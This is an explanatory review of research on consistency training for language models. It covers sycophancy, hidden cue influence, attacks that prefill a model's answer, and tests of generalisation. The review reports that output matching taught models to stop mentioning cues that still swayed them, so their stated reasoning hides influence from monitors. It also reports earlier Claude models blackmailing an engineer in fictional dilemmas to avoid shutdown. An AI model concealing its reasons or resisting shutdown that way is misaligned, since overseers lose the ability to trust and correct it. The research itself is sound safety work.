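The researchers prove that selecting the highest-scoring of several answers makes misbehaviour more common if it is more likely in higher-scoring answers. For example, if half of a model's answers are sycophantic and these always score higher than the rest, the highest-scoring of three is sycophantic 87.5% of the time. In most of the experiments, however, the scores barely predicted misbehaviour. Selection also cannot explain the rise in sycophancy under output and activation matching, which do not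 choose among answers.

A developer who starts from an instruction-tuned model has less reason to worry about sycophancy. Across two sizes of Llama, the methods increased sycophancy by 19.8 points in base models, which have no instruction training, but barely changed it in the instruction-tuned versions. Safety tests after training are still necessary because the average compliance score on a benchmark of harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

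### Hiding the influence of a cue

Output matching also trains a model not to mention the cue. The target answer comes from a prompt without the cue, so it never mentions the cue, and the loss penalises any answer that does. Even if the cue is irrelevant to which option is correct, an honest account of why the model chose that option would include it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn not to mention cues that still influence them, in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. Such omissions would matter to developers who read a model's reasoning to detect problems.

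They trained two open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 billion), on multiple-choice questions that came with someone else's argument for a wrong answer. They tested the models on harder questions with this cue and five others, such as a black square that marks the correct option in the examples and a wrong one in the test question. They counted how often the response mentioned the cue among questions where adding it switched the answer to the cued option. Output matching substantially reduced these mentions in both models, with the trained cue and on average with the five new ones. Control models trained only on clean prompts did not show this drop.

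On the new cues, output matching did not significantly reduce GPT-OSS's average switching rate, but mentions of the cue still fell. This makes it less convincing to attribute the fall to accidental switches. The researchers sampled one answer with the cue and one without, so a model can change its answer by chance, in which case it has no influence to report. Such switches would make up more of the remainder if training had removed most of the real influence. Mentions are still an imperfect measure of honesty.

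Imran and colleagues propose matching only the rate of a chosen outcome. For each question, their method samples 128 answers with the cue and 128 without it, and calculates how often each set picks the cued option. Let p be the rate with the cue and p_ref the rate without it. Let T be 1 if a particular answer picks the cued option and 0 otherwise. Each answer to the wrapped prompt earns

```
reward = −( p − p_ref ) · ( T − p )
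```

Suppose the model picks the cued option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. An answer that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other answer earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Reinforcement learning makes the cued option less common until the two rates match and the reward is zero. The reward does not depend on the wording, so the model can mention the user's argument and reject it. The method compares rates separately for each question, so a shift towards the cue on one question cannot cancel a shift away from it on another, as it could under a penalty on overall averages.

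On the trained cue, output matching reduced switching more than rate matching did. On the new cues, the two methods did equally well for Llama, and rate matching did better for GPT-OSS. Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of any new cue in either model, though it did reduce GPT-OSS's mentions of the trained one. An outcome-based reward can still discourage mentions indirectly if the answers that mention a cue are usually the ones that follow it.

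Rate matching needed only 64 questions to have a significant effect, while output matching needed at least 2,000. But rate matching samples 256 answers per question, or 16,384 in total, so it uses fewer questions and more computation. The evidence comes from two small models answering multiple-choice questions.

### Generalising to other cues

The value of consistency training depends heavily on how it changes a model's response to cues that the developer did not anticipate. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with suggested answers as the only cue, then tested it on eight others. The table shows how many percentage points each cue added to the rate of biased answers.

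| Influence | Before training | Control | Output matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square beside an option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong answer already given by the model | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
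| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight untrained influences | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The bias from the untrained influences fell by 37% on average. The effect of training extended well beyond suggested answers, but training had little effect on the bias from arguments and no more effect than the control on the bias from the order of the options. Chua and colleagues suggest that a bias towards certain positions contains no text for the model to ignore. There is also no clean prompt to pair with a biased one, because options have to appear in some order. Training also did not make answers more consistent across paraphrases of the same question.

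Variety in the training pairs helped. When the pairs used a single wording of the suggestion instead of many, the average reduction for untrained influences was 20%. Classifiers trained on a narrow range of edits also generalized narrowly.

### Fixed targets or fresh answers

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models tend to memorise the surface form of fixed target answers. In their alternative, the model being trained, called the student, reads the wrapped prompt and writes its own answer. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, reads the clean prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. For each token, training reduces

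```
δ = log P_student( token | wrapped prompt, answer so far )
  − log P_teacher( token | clean prompt, answer so far )
```

If the student gives the token "C" a probability of 0.6 after reading a prompt that suggests C, and the teacher gives it 0.1, then δ is log(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8, and training makes C less likely. The student learns from the sentences it writes, including those where it has started to defer to the user. Fixed targets contain only sentences written without the cue, so they include no examples of recovering after starting to defer.

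Across three open models, the new method reduced the average rate at which a model adopted the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while training on fixed targets reduced it to 11.2%. Fixed-target training against sycophancy also lowered GPT-OSS's scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while the new method kept them within about seven points of where they started.

For harmful requests, the researchers trained an attacking model against each defended model. These attackers succeeded on about 12% and 4% of new harmful behaviours against two Qwen models trained on fixed targets, and on 0% and 1% after on-policy training. The size of on-policy training's advantage is uncertain, because the paper's abstract gives an average defence rate of 87% for fixed targets, lower than these results imply. The comparison also used a learning rate ten times as high for fixed targets, with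 five to nine passes through data built from 100 harmful requests, whereas Irpan and colleagues made one pass through a larger set. Some of the damage may therefore come from those settings.

These results favour fresh answers but do not establish that fixed targets fail because of memorisation. The sycophancy test used new questions, but its cues were of the same general kinds as the training cues, such as hedged opinions and appeals to expertise. A direct test would compare trained wordings with new wordings and new kinds of cue. Chua and colleagues found that fixed targets reduced several biases the model had never trained on, which counts against the strongest version of the memorisation claim. The smaller benefit from a single wording supports a weaker version, in which the model partly learns the particular phrases.

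Han and colleagues ran a more demanding test of generalisation on safety warnings. The teacher saw a relevant safety fact, such as that a toddler can choke on whole cherry tomatoes, while the student saw only the user's request for a recipe. The test facts came from different subject areas than the training facts. On-policy training did better than training on fixed targets for two of the three models and equally well for the third.

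### Constraining attention and other layers

A constraint deeper inside the model might generalise better. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), Gautam, Shah and colleagues tried two further internal targets. One is to match attention weights across the two prompts. These weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. The other is to match activations inside the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Both methods train only the attention parameters, so the model has to learn to pass the same information to the frozen MLP layers whether or not the cue is present.

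The internal methods failed against attacks that write the opening words of the model's answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so the prompt's activations are the same with or without those words, and these methods have nothing to correct. Output matching reduced the success rate of these attacks to zero.

In another test, biographical facts in the prompt gradually led a model to adopt a person's identity. Output matching and MLP matching both eliminated this, but MLP matching also made the model insensitive to information it still needed, so it could no longer discuss harmless biographical facts constructively.

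Training a model to resist one problem sometimes helped with another. Output matching on disguised harmful requests also reduced sycophancy, although the training data contained no sycophancy prompts. But output matching that taught a model to stay calm and engaged after repeated rejection made it worse at refusing harmful requests. Gautam and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on which correction a model learns. Staying engaged is appropriate after repeated rejection but not when a request is dangerous, so the model had not simply learned to ignore irrelevant text.

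### Cases that resemble the test

A model can do well on a test because its training data resemble the test, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's earlier Claude models sometimes acted badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which it behaved well. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%.

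The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell to about 3% when researchers improved the training responses. They prompted the model with added instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, sampled its responses, and removed the instructions before training. As in consistency training, the model learns to respond to one prompt as it did to another. Yet training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so a developer who looked only at the original test would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

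A dataset less similar to the test worked better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. With 3 million tokens, it matched the test results of a test-like dataset about 28 times as large, and it produced the best overall result on the audit. Misbehaviour on the original test was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, so the quality of the responses mattered as well as the variety of situations and their difference from the test.

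Training examples alone also do not determine how a model will generalise. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that models given different documents about their intended behaviour before identical fine-tuning could adopt different values. In consistency training, the same pairs could therefore teach one model to disregard irrelevant opinions in general and another only a narrow response to certain phrases.

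### What a fair test holds out

To test whether invariance extends beyond the trained pairs, a developer should leave out of training whatever they hope the model will generalise to. For a model trained on "I think the answer is B", four kinds of change to the prompt make informative tests.

- *Edit type:* the test expresses the same attribute differently. The user might defend B over several messages, or ask why B is correct, without ever saying "I think".
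- *Attribute:* the test uses a different irrelevant influence, such as a misleading symbol or an unrelated fact. Chua and colleagues and Imran and colleagues both did this.
- *Task:* the model does a different kind of work. The sycophancy experiments described here use multiple-choice questions or short arithmetic problems, so they give little evidence about a model that reviews a user's essay or business plan.
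- *Natural shift:* the test uses conversations in which real users express their own opinions, with no inserted cue.

Holding out only one of these can be misleading. New questions with familiar cues test whether the model has memorised the questions, but reveal little about whether it recognises a user's opinion in another form. Political Consistency Training passed a test on differently worded requests, but that test still measured political even-handedness. A paraphrase baseline is also useful because a model may have become less sensitive to wording in general.

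The matching tests of sensitivity should include prompts in which the user suggests the right answer, to show whether the model has simply learned to disagree. They should sometimes give harmless requests the same elaborate framing as harmful ones. They should also add some details that ought to change the answer, such as an allergy in a recipe request.

Natural conversations are the hardest to test, because a user's opinion may affect the whole prompt and leave no neutral version to compare. A developer could compare the model's accuracy when users are right with its accuracy when they are wrong. But people are more often wrong about difficult questions, and the model would probably do worse on those anyway. The developer would have to match questions by difficulty, for example by asking the model each question in neutral words. The neutral versions would have to omit the user's opinion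 but keep any information that the answer needs.
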